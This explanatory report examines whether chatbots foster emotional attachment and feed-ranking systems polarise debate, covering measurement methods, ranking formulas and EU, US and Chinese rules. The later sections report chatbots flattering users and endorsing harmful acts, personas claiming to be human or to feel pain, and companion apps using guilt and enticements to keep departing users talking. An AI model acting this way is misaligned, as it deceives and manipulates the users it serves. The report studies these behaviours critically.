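# Do AI systems encourage emotional attachment or polarise public debate, and how can such effects be assessed?

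## What do attachment and polarisation mean, and what kinds of AI system might cause them?

Concerns about emotional attachment centre on chatbots, programs that people talk to by text or voice. Some are general assistants, such as ChatGPT. Others are AI companions, which people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Concerns about political polarisation centre on recommender systems, which select and order the posts, videos or articles each user sees, although chatbots discuss politics too.

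*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes interviews with 14 users of Replika, a companion app. They talked to it every day, for anything from a few minutes to hours. Some kept the app open while they worked, and others talked to it before bed. People can grow just as fond of a general assistant. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in 2025, one user wrote, "I lost my only friend overnight" (Princeton CITP, *Emotional Reliance on AI*).

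On the social network X, ranking software predicts from a user's past behaviour which posts they will engage with, and orders their feed largely on that basis, as Hutchinson (2026) explains in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. Someone who has spent months replying to political arguments will probably see more of them.

### How the two kinds of system work

To build a chatbot, developers first train a large language model on a vast body of text, from which it learns to continue a passage plausibly. Then they adjust it towards answers that people like. In the classic method, people compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices, and then tunes the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers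 now also use synthetic training data, generated from documents that set out how a model should behave, but that human feedback still plays a central part. People tend to approve of agreement and praise, so training on their feedback can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the facts or their interests warrant. Most preference data also record what somebody liked at the time, which may differ from what serves that person over a year of daily conversation.

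A recommender learns from behaviour instead of stated preferences. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at LinkedIn, which has 1.2 billion members. The system first gathers candidate posts from several sources. For each post, a model trained on what members did with earlier posts predicts how likely a member is to take each of several actions, such as commenting or lingering past a set time. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total. Business rules then adjust the list. An earlier LinkedIn paper, *From Features to Transformers* (2025), describes the same kind of weighted sum for likes, comments, shares, votes, clicks and long viewing.

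A stripped-down version with three actions looks like this, where P stands for a predicted probability and "long view" means that the user stays on the post beyond some threshold:

score = 1 × P(click) + 10 × P(reply) + 2 × P(long view)

Here are three invented posts and their scores. The last column shows what happens if the platform cuts the weight on replies from 10 to 1.

| Post | P(click) | P(reply) | P(long view) | Score | Score with reply weight 1 |
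|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the opposing party | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2.35 | 1.00 |
| Guide to the new bus timetable | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 1.21 |
| A friend's holiday photographs | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.75 |

The political attack ranks first under the original weights, and the bus timetable ranks first under the new ones. The attack ranks first under the original weights because the model predicts that people will reply to it and the platform has chosen to give replies a large weight, even though the formula includes no term for politics or anger.

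Real weights vary just as widely. In August 2026, X's code gave about 20 points to a share by copied link, 5 to a reply, 4 to a follow, 1 to a repost and 0.5 to a like, according to Hutchinson's account of a Business Insider report. Some weights are negative. The code X published in January 2026 lowers a post's score if the user seems likely to block or report its author, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. These figures go out of date quickly. When X, then called Twitter, first published its formula in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the weights were kept outside the code because staff needed to change them so often. Narayanan saw no sign at the time that Twitter predicted how long a user would pause over a post, which the 2026 code does.

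### Attachment, dependence and over-reliance

The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, and later researchers extended it to romantic partners, pets and objects. De Freitas lists four established markers of attachment: a person tries to stay close to the other party, suffers when separated from it, turns to it for comfort in distress, and gains from it the confidence to do other things. De Freitas concedes that, for chatbots, the evidence for the last marker is the most tentative. Based on the other three, a working definition of emotional attachment to an AI system is a bond in which a person seeks closeness to the system, takes comfort from it and is distressed to lose it.

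None of that is harmful in itself. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, in *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), describe a spectrum that runs from something like a child's love of a toy to cases where the person finds it very hard, or impossible, to give the technology up. The far end is emotional dependence, in which attachment has become a need and the person struggles without the system or neglects other sources of support. Nguyen, Li and colleagues, in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), argue that intensity alone cannot determine where attachment becomes a problem, since somebody would then have to decide how much comfort from a machine is too much. They look instead for reliance that is compulsive, shuts out other people or weakens the user's own judgement. They also distinguish such behaviour from its consequences. Of 114 conversations donated by users of Replika and a rival app, Character.AI,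 63.2% contained at least one such behaviour, while 10.5% contained visible signs of harm. That wide gap suggests the distinction is right, although the conversations came from volunteers, so the percentages are weak evidence about users in general.

Discussions of attachment to AI often use the word "parasocial", which causes some confusion. A parasocial bond is one-sided, classically with a celebrity who does not know the fan exists. A chatbot answers, remembers and asks questions, and *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) points out that such exchanges can feel reciprocal even when they are not. De Freitas classes AI companions as reciprocal because they respond to what the user does. Manzini and colleagues call the relationship one-sided because, on their assumption that current systems have no experiences, only the human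 has feelings at stake. These descriptions can both be true, since the first concerns behaviour and the second concerns feelings.

Practical over-reliance, which is distinct from emotional attachment, means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, as when a driver follows a navigation app onto a closed road. Either can occur without the other. An accountant may over-rely on a chatbot for tax rules and feel nothing when the subscription lapses, while someone deeply attached to an AI companion may not trust it to add up a bill.

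Researchers mostly measure attachment by asking users about it. In a trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, participants rated each week, from 0 to 100, how sad they felt when their conversations with the chatbot ended. Other questionnaires use the two dimensions that psychologists apply to adult relationships, anxiety and avoidance. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) quotes an anxiety item, "I often want the AI to express intimacy and commitment to me". Dependence can also show in what users write. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to grade conversations on separate scales for attachment and dependency. "You understand me better than anyone" would count as moderate attachment, and "I can't get through my day without you" as severe dependency. A direct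 test of practical over-reliance is to plant wrong answers and count how many people accept them.

Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots or result from using them, and it has its own standard measure, the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Its short form has three questions about how often respondents lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. Each answer is scored from 1 (hardly ever) to 3 (often), so totals range from 3 to 9.

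### Two kinds of polarisation, and a third thing

Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing political side. Ideological polarisation is the distance between people's or groups' positions on policy. The two do not always occur together. For example, supporters of rival parties may want nearly the same pension age but still not want their children to marry someone who supports the other party.

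The usual measure of affective polarisation is the feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate how warmly they feel towards each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other 25 has a gap of 55. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) mentions ratings of the other side's character traits as a second common measure. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment with alternative ways of ordering social media feeds, combined the thermometer with a question about how comfortable people would be having friends from the opposing party.

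Researchers measure ideological polarisation by asking people about policy. In a typical question, respondents place themselves on a scale from 1 (much lower public spending and fewer services) to 7 (much higher spending and more services). The distance between the average positions of the two parties' supporters is one measure of polarisation on that issue.

Public debate can also become simpler, with people raising fewer considerations, or more uniform, with more people making the same points in the same words. Neither change is polarisation. If everybody took their arguments from the same chatbot, opinions might converge while the debate became less varied. Two camps could also move apart while each reduced its case to a slogan. Feeling thermometers and policy scales would miss the loss of variety in both examples, so researchers count the distinct arguments in texts or measure how similar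 essays are to each other. Surveys can measure simplicity by asking people to list the best reasons they know for the view they oppose.

### How to read an effect

If regular users of a companion app are lonelier than other people, the app may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have been more likely to start using it. The second possibility is an example of confounding, a misleading association that arises because a third factor, here earlier loneliness, affects both use of the system and the outcome. Studies of recommenders face the same difficulty. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* reports that, in observational studies, people who see more content from the other side tend to feel more warmly towards it, but people who already felt warmly may have been more willing to follow accounts that post it.

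A randomised trial deals with this by assigning people to groups by chance. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one chatbot that differed in how strongly they invited a bond, for example by simulating emotion or showing signs of personal interest in the user. With groups of that size, random assignment spreads loneliness, sociability and every other trait about evenly across the versions, whether or not anyone measured them. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the chatbot's behaviour caused the difference.

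Kirk and colleagues report the difference in percentage points. Averaged over the weekly ratings, sadness when the conversations ended was about 6 points higher on the 0–100 scale with the versions that sought a relationship than with those that avoided one, and the gap widened over the month. Percentage points also describe the gap between two shares. If 10% of one group and 16% of another would miss their chatbot, the difference is 6 percentage points. The second share is also 60% larger than the first, and headlines tend to use that figure.

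Studies that use different scales are usually compared in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reports that its altered feeds lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. Men's heights have a standard deviation of roughly 7 centimetres, so the same effect on height would be about 2 millimetres. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the two parties shrank by 1.5 points. The result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large if the feeds had no effect. Even a very small effect can be statistically significant if the trial is large enough.

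### One person and a whole population

Attachment is something an individual has, while polarisation is a pattern across many people. A widower who cannot sleep without talking to his chatbot is attached to it, whatever anybody else does. To see how polarisation differs, consider ten voters who all start at 4 on the seven-point spending scale. If five move to 3 and five to 5, the electorate has split into two camps, although nobody has moved more than one step or holds an extreme view. If all ten move to 6 instead, they have all changed their minds, but the group is no more divided than before. A single voter's thermometer gap measures that voter's partisan feeling, so showing whether a country is polarising requires gaps from many voters.

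Averages are more useful for measuring polarisation than attachment. If a companion app raised distress at separation by 30 points in one user out of a hundred and left the other 99 unchanged, the average would rise by only 0.3 points. Most trials would fail to detect that rise, even though one user was badly affected. With polarisation, a shift too small for any voter to notice might matter if it reached a whole electorate. Feeds could also affect people who never use them, because politicians and journalists write with feeds in mind. A trial that changes the feeds of a few thousand volunteers cannot measure this indirect effect.

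## What are developers asked to assess?

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a panel of independent experts, the High-Level Expert Group on AI. In April 2019 the group published ethics guidelines that included a trial checklist for organisations that build or use AI. The checklist was an impact assessment, a set of questions that an organisation answers about a system's likely effects. Under the heading of social impact, developers of systems that interact directly with people had to consider whether the system "encourages humans to develop attachment and empathy towards the system". They also had to consider whether it "clearly signals that its social interaction is simulated" and that it cannot understand or feel.

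Answering these questions was voluntary, and the guidelines warned that a completed checklist was not evidence of legal compliance. Still, the law firm Reed Smith's *Is your AI trustworthy?* reports that more than 450 stakeholders signed up to try the checklist before the trial closed. The High-Level Expert Group on AI used their feedback and fifty in-depth interviews at selected companies to write the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, published in July 2020.

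### How the final list changed the questions

In ALTAI, the group moved attachment to a part called "human agency and oversight", which is about whether people stay in control of their own decisions. The group also combined attachment with two other concerns, so developers consider whether a system risks "creating human attachment, stimulating addictive behaviour, or manipulating user behaviour", and then describe what they have done about each. These effects can occur separately. A patient may grow fond of a chatbot that does not manipulate her, and a shopping assistant can manipulate customers who feel nothing for it. A separate question covers practical over-reliance.

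The follow-up question on attachment concerns users who "develop a disproportionate attachment". "Disproportionate" is a sensible addition because it implies that some attachment is acceptable, but the group did not say what the attachment should be proportionate to.

The group also dropped a useful requirement for developers to show that their system makes clear its sociability is simulated. Developers still state whether the system simulates social interaction and whether users know that they are dealing with an AI. A companion app could satisfy this disclosure question by displaying "AI chatbot" on every screen, and still tell its users each morning that it had missed them.

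A separate part, on societal well-being, covers effects on public life. Its main question is whether the system could have "a negative impact on society at large or democracy", and developers are also asked to consider people who never use the system. The introduction to this part gives examples, including systems that "amplify fake news" or "segregate the electorate".

Neither the 2019 nor the 2020 questions mention polarisation. The closest they come is segregating the electorate, which is different. A recommender that showed each party's supporters only their own side's posts would segregate them, whether or not they came to dislike each other more. If it instead showed them the most insulting posts from the other side, it might polarise them without segregating them. The questions also don't cover whether debate becomes simpler or more uniform.

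UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is for a different audience, mainly government officials who buy AI systems. They first describe the project and justify using AI at all. Then they work through UNESCO's ethical principles, recording for each one what safeguards exist and what good or harm the system might do. The assessment is voluntary, but officials can send some of its questions to bidders and use the answers to help choose a supplier. For example, an education ministry that wanted a homework chatbot could ask each bidder what happens when pupils start confiding in it, and write limits on such use into the contract. UNESCO also encourages governments to publish the completed assessment and revisit it regularly once the system is in use.

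UNESCO arranged the main part under headings such as safety, fairness, privacy, human oversight and public awareness. None of the headings is about public debate, so officials worried about polarisation would have to address it under one of them.

### European law already in force

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. The Commission designates services as very large if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The risks include negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute, and Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. Article 34 doesn't mention polarisation, but making political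 opponents hate each other would almost certainly count as a negative effect on civic discourse.

Regulators have used the law against addictive design. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, describes a preliminary finding against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its recommender system. In April 2026 the Commission also made a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risks of under-13s using Instagram and Facebook. The European Commission (2026) says it may use its enforcement powers if it considers an assessment not "diligent" or the remedies ineffective.

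Article 28 requires smaller platforms that are open to minors to keep minors safe, unless the company counts as a micro or small enterprise. Galissaire notes that the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on that article cover changing recommender systems and turning off, by default, features that can encourage excessive use.

The DSA fits chatbots badly because lawmakers wrote it for services that host or index other people's content. In May 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, called on the EU to designate large standalone chatbots as very large search engines and to add chatbots as a separate category when it reviews the law in 2027. CCDH (2026) also called for thorough risk assessments of chatbots built into the big platforms.

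The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers chatbots more naturally, but it contains little about attachment. Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This prevents one kind of deception but does much less about attachment, since people who use Replika already know that it is an app.

Article 5 is stricter. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, points out in Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety*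 that this ban covers all AI systems, including the many chatbots that otherwise have only transparency duties.

Those conditions are hard to apply to a friendship. Suppose a student talks to an AI companion for a few minutes a night in September and for four hours a night by March, and has stopped seeing friends. No single message made the student do this, and it would be difficult to identify the decision that the chatbot distorted. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which a law clinic at Sciences Po produced with the European consumer organisation BEUC, reviewed the law and tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. It concludes that Article 5 has limited reach over AI companions, partly because it is uncertain which practices count as manipulative. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* makes the related criticism that the AI Act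 is poorly suited to harms that develop over time, within a relationship, and without anyone necessarily intending them.

The act also requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. By February 2026 the EU had set up a taskforce of signatories to help put the code into effect, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). The code specifies four risks that every signatory must assess. One is harmful manipulation, roughly the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers. That description would cover a model that ran a covert political campaign, but not one that millions of people merely grew fond of. However, signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four.

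Two European Parliament researchers, Negreiro and Anaç (2026), wrote in May 2026 that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions.

### The KIDS Act and the dispute over memory

Four months later, on 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed one for minors. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* covers social media, video platforms, games, app stores and chatbots. The proposal will not become law until the European Parliament and the member states agree to it, as Smalley (2026) explains in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*.

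Article 14 would require providers of chatbots that minors can use to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Providers would also have to assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards. Roeingh notes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026) that the proposal defines AI companions and general chatbots separately but gives both the same duties. This makes sense, since people also grow attached to general assistants.

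Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the aim more broadly, saying that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Article 14 is narrower, targeting emotional engagement that is likely to end in dependence and leaving the rest legal. Roeingh thinks providers will struggle to distinguish the two. A child may come back to the same chatbot every day and take comfort from it without obvious harm, and a design that suits a 17-year-old may be wrong for a 10-year-old. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly cover how developers train models, even though training is one source of the sycophancy that can make a chatbot feel like a friend.

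The most disputed part of the article would bar a chatbot from using what it learned from a minor in one conversation when it talks to that minor again, unless safety requires it. The Commission argues that lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. An Italian MP, Giulia Pastorella, has proposed a similar national bill. Dawn's *Love, not bots*, a newspaper column sympathetic to the bill, summarises the reasoning as "you cannot build a relationship without memory".

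Roeingh points out that if a child mentions suicidal thoughts one evening, a chatbot with no record of them the next morning may miss what matters most. The safety exception is meant for such cases but is awkward to use. To know which parts of earlier conversations bear on safety, a provider has to keep those conversations, or at least screen them and store the results. The more thoroughly it does this, the more sensitive information it holds about the child, which the limit is partly meant to prevent.

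Limiting memory also makes AI systems less useful for ordinary tasks. A tutoring system, for example, teaches less well if it forgets every night which fractions a pupil found hard. Adults might be affected too, because Galissaire explains that the act's design duties apply by default until a provider has established that the user is over 18. An adult who declines an age check might therefore get the version with limited memory.

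It is uncertain how much attachment the limit would prevent. Memory surely makes a chatbot feel more like someone who knows the user, but a chatbot without it can still use affectionate language, and a child can tell it the same story again. Much would also depend on what counts as a new conversation. If a child could keep one thread open for six months, the chatbot might retain much of it without breaking the rule. The case for the limit is strongest for apps that use memory mainly to deepen a bond and weakest for homework help, but the proposal would apply equally to both.

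Article 9 of the act would also forbid social media and video platforms from using designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, such as endless feeds without meaningful breaks. Galissaire describes other obligations on recommender systems, but the proposal is about protecting children, and political polarisation mostly concerns adults.

### The United States and China

American states have focused on suicide prevention and disclosure. California's SB 243, which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing suicide, tell users that they are talking to an AI, and give minors regular reminders (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025). Rogers (2026), writing for a company that tracks legislation, adds that the reminders include prompts to take a break and that operators must block sexually explicit content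 for minors. Rogers interprets the law as covering general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as apps built around fictional characters. The governor vetoed a related bill, AB 1064, that would have restricted minors' access to AI companions.

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and protects users of all ages. Operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also tell users, at the start and at least every three hours of continued use, that they are not talking to a human.

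Neither state requires operators to assess whether their products cause emotional dependence. A bill that two Democrats in the US House of Representatives proposed in July 2026 would require chatbot developers to assess this risk regularly and to disable harmful design features for minors (Whitford, 2026). Of the American measures discussed here, the bill comes closest to the question that the European experts put to developers in 2019.

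China's internet regulator went further in its December 2025 draft rules for human-like AI services. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and intervene if they found signs of addiction. They would also have to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use. They could not design services to replace users' social contact, and services with a million registered users would need a security assessment. Assessing each user's dependence addresses the problem directly, but it requires companies to analyse very private conversations continuously and decide when a user's feelings justify intervening.

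The penalties vary as much as the duties:

| Rule | Whom it protects | Who enforces it | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | Users and society | Nobody | None |
| UNESCO's assessment | People affected by the system | The government buying it, if it chooses | Contract terms, or losing the bid |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Users and society in the EU | European Commission | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
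| AI Act, Article 5 | Anyone in the EU | Mainly national authorities | Fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, duties for the most powerful models | Society in the EU | The Commission's AI Office | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| KIDS Act (proposed) | Minors in the EU | For chatbots, the AI Act's authorities | Fine of up to 6% |
| California, SB 243 | All users, with extra duties towards minors | Injured users, through the courts | Damages and court orders |
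| New York's companion law | All users | State attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| China (December 2025 draft) | All users, with extra duties towards minors | Internet regulator and other authorities | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension |

The figure for the KIDS Act comes from Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*.

### What would count as an answer?

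To answer the High-Level Expert Group on AI's question about attachment, a company must first choose a measure. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of over-reliance in about six times as many conversations as visible harm, so choosing one measure over the other could change the answer sixfold. The company also needs a comparison, such as a colder version of the same chatbot, a rival product or no chatbot at all. Finally, it must decide how long to run the test. The effect on sadness that Kirk and colleagues measured grew over the month, so a one-week test might have made the warmer chatbot look safer than it was.

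Even with good data, the company would need a threshold. Suppose that 0.1% of its users, or 2,000 people, become severely dependent. The checklist doesn't specify whether to judge this by the small percentage or by the number of people, and the laws are little clearer. "Likely to create emotional dependencies" could mean likely for the average child, or for at least a few children among many thousands. A platform assessing its effect on civic discourse has the same problem. If it found that its feed widens the gap between the parties on the feeling thermometer by 1.5 points, it could not tell from Article 34 whether that effect is serious.

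Where the rules set numerical requirements, these mostly cover what the product does. New York's three-hour reminders and China's two-hour reminders are easy to program and check, but a company can prove that it displayed every reminder without knowing whether any user became less dependent.

This illustrates a long-standing criticism of impact assessments. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that the "impacts" in such documents are constructs that organisations can measure and manage, and that they may correspond poorly to the harms people suffer. Time spent is convenient to measure because every company already records it, but an assessment based on it would flag a blind person who uses a chatbot all day to read labels and letters, with no ill effect, and miss a teenager who spends twenty minutes a night telling it things that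 nobody else knows and may be in trouble.

Defenders of open questions reasonably reply that no single measure could suit every system, since the same list has to serve a bank's fraud detector and an app that plays the user's girlfriend. The High-Level Expert Group on AI invited organisations to drop or add questions, and described the purpose as "encouraging thoughtful reflection". UNESCO likewise wants to give buyers room to think, with answers as detailed as the scale of the project warrants. A team that considers attachment while it is still designing a chatbot can remove the line about missing the user with almost no effort, but removing it is harder after a million people have grown used to hearing it.

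Reflection is difficult to check, however. A company could write that it has "considered the risk of attachment" after a six-month trial or after a short meeting. Questions about observable behaviour partly solve this problem. British government guidance on AI products for schools, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality*, warns against systems that "imply emotions, consciousness or personhood" or try to "cultivate personal relationships with users". An outsider can look for these behaviours in transcripts, and two inspectors would probably agree on whether they were there, though finding them would not show that any pupil had become dependent.

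Open questions work best when developers must state the measure, comparison, time span and threshold they used, so that a regulator can object to those choices. The DSA comes nearest to this, because the Commission can reject a careless assessment and the largest platforms must pay for independent audits. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* argues that some vulnerabilities emerge only through continued use. If so, assessment before release would miss them. The KIDS Act would therefore require monitoring after release, but Roeingh points out that micro and small enterprises would be exempt. The EU usually defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff, and a firm of that size can run a companion app with very many users.

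## How do chatbots come to invite attachment, and how many people form it?

Most of the chatbot features that invite attachment are partly a product choice and partly a by-product of training. Assessors need to know which behaviours the company chose, because a scripted line is easier to remove than a behaviour learned in training.

### What makes a chatbot feel like company

Human-like language is largely a by-product of training. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, so a model easily writes like someone who says "I", sympathises and asks how the day went. Companies then decide how much of this to keep. Replika advertises itself as "The AI companion who cares". Kirk and colleagues could turn relationship-seeking behaviour up or down in a single chatbot.

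Users often respond to these cues without meaning to. In a qualitative study by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, some adults treated AI as a person, "often unconsciously", and some used it for company while working from home, according to Mad Cornish Projectionist's *While British Adults Are Less Active on Social Media*. People also say goodbye to chatbots, as they would to a person. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a well-being app, and in more than half of the longest ones.

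Chatbots are available at all hours unless a company deliberately limits them, so they can reply when a person's friends are asleep. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions to learn why people take their troubles to chatbots. The attractions included anonymity, lack of judgement, not feeling like a burden and getting a reply at any hour. People who post about such conversations are unusual, so the study is better evidence of why chatbots appeal than of how many people they appeal to.

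Simulated self-disclosure, in which a chatbot describes feelings or experiences of its own, is easy to find. In *The Ticker Tape*, the legal scholar Andelka Phillips collected chatbots' replies to the question of whether they were human. In November 2026 one Character.AI persona answered yes, and another, playing Oscar Wilde, said it felt pain and joy. A chatbot on a rival app, Nastia, said it was "not quite human" but felt "very much alive". These few transcripts cannot show how common such replies are. Companies choose to offer personas and to let them stay in character when a user asks whether they are human, while the model generates the particular words.

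De Freitas suggests that a chatbot that describes its own needs appeals to people's urge to look after others as well as their urge to seek comfort. Leaving it then means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning somebody who seems to need help. The theory can be tested, but the evidence for it so far is indirect.

Memory is the most clearly deliberate feature, because a language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless engineers store notes or transcripts and feed them back in. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that memory speeds up attachment, and they want regulators to cap it in emotionally supportive conversations. But the main trial they rely on varied the topics people discussed and didn't test the effect of memory. The case for the KIDS Act's limit on memory therefore rests more on a plausible argument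 than on experimental evidence.

### Why training can favour flattery

Suppose a user writes that she shouted at her sister for arriving late to dinner. Answer A says her anger was justified. Answer B sympathises and asks why the sister was late. The developer has people compare the two answers, and 60% prefer A.

The preference model gives each answer a score, r, such that

P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

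A 60% preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.41 between the scores. The developer then tunes the chatbot towards higher scores while keeping it close to the original model. In the standard mathematical treatment, the best achievable balance is

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

where β sets how strongly the developer holds the chatbot to its original behaviour. If the chatbot began by giving the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, it ends up giving A about 58 times for every B, or 98% of the time. Four raters in ten wanted the question about the sister, but hardly any user will now receive it.

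These numbers are invented, and real training may stop well short of that balance, but the example shows how a mild preference among raters can become a near-universal habit in a chatbot. The raters also saw only one exchange and never learned whether the user made up with her sister. An answer that prolonged the quarrel would therefore score as highly as one that ended it, if both pleased her equally at the time. Developers could ask users a month later whether the advice helped, but those answers would arrive slowly, and it would be hard to tell which of a hundred conversations had helped.

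### What flattery does to people

The best-known evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The researchers first gave 11 leading models three sets of prompts: 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then used a language model to count how often the replies explicitly endorsed what the user had done.

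Overall, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then tested the effects. In two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

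After the live conversations, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others did (1.04 points on a seven-point scale). They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (0.49 points). The effects in the imagined dilemmas were larger. Cheng and colleagues also found that 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

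Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the system more, and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them. Yet many participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so people may know that chatbots flatter users and still not notice when it happens to them.

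In one of the imagined dilemmas, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the chatbot's replies, making some warm and informal and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no detectable effect on how willing people were to apologise or to use the chatbot again, whereas replies that agreed with them made them more willing to use it again. Tone could still matter over months, but the experiment could not test this because it covered only a single exchange.

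The study has two other limits. It compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may come from disapproval prompting apologies rather than endorsement discouraging them. And although the title mentions dependence, the experiments measured trust and a stated intention to return, minutes after a single session. Those may be early steps towards dependence, but many people trust and return to an adviser without becoming dependent.

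Cheng and colleagues argue that the preference for flattery creates a feedback loop: users reward flattery, training on their ratings strengthens it, and companies have little reason to object because it brings people back. The experiments support the claim that users reward flattery. That training then strengthens it is an inference, although it would explain why models from several competing companies flatter users.

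### Chatbots that hold on to people who try to leave

De Freitas and colleagues audited how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the app before saying it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app, and two of them judged whether each reply to the goodbye was an attempt to manipulate the user into staying.

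| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, tempted the user with a secret or a selfie, or described grabbing the user by the arm.

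A follow-up experiment tested whether such replies keep people in the conversation. After talking to a chatbot for 15 minutes, 1,161 American adults said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. Those who got a plain farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, compared with 0.23 after a plain farewell. Those who read the neediest reply, "I exist solely for you, remember?", stayed for 42 seconds.

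Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, but guilt and enjoyment did not. About three-quarters of the participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to go. These tactics can evidently keep people talking even when they feel no bond with the chatbot, so extra time in an app is poor evidence of attachment. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might well feel guilty about leaving, but a 15-minute conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot could not show this.

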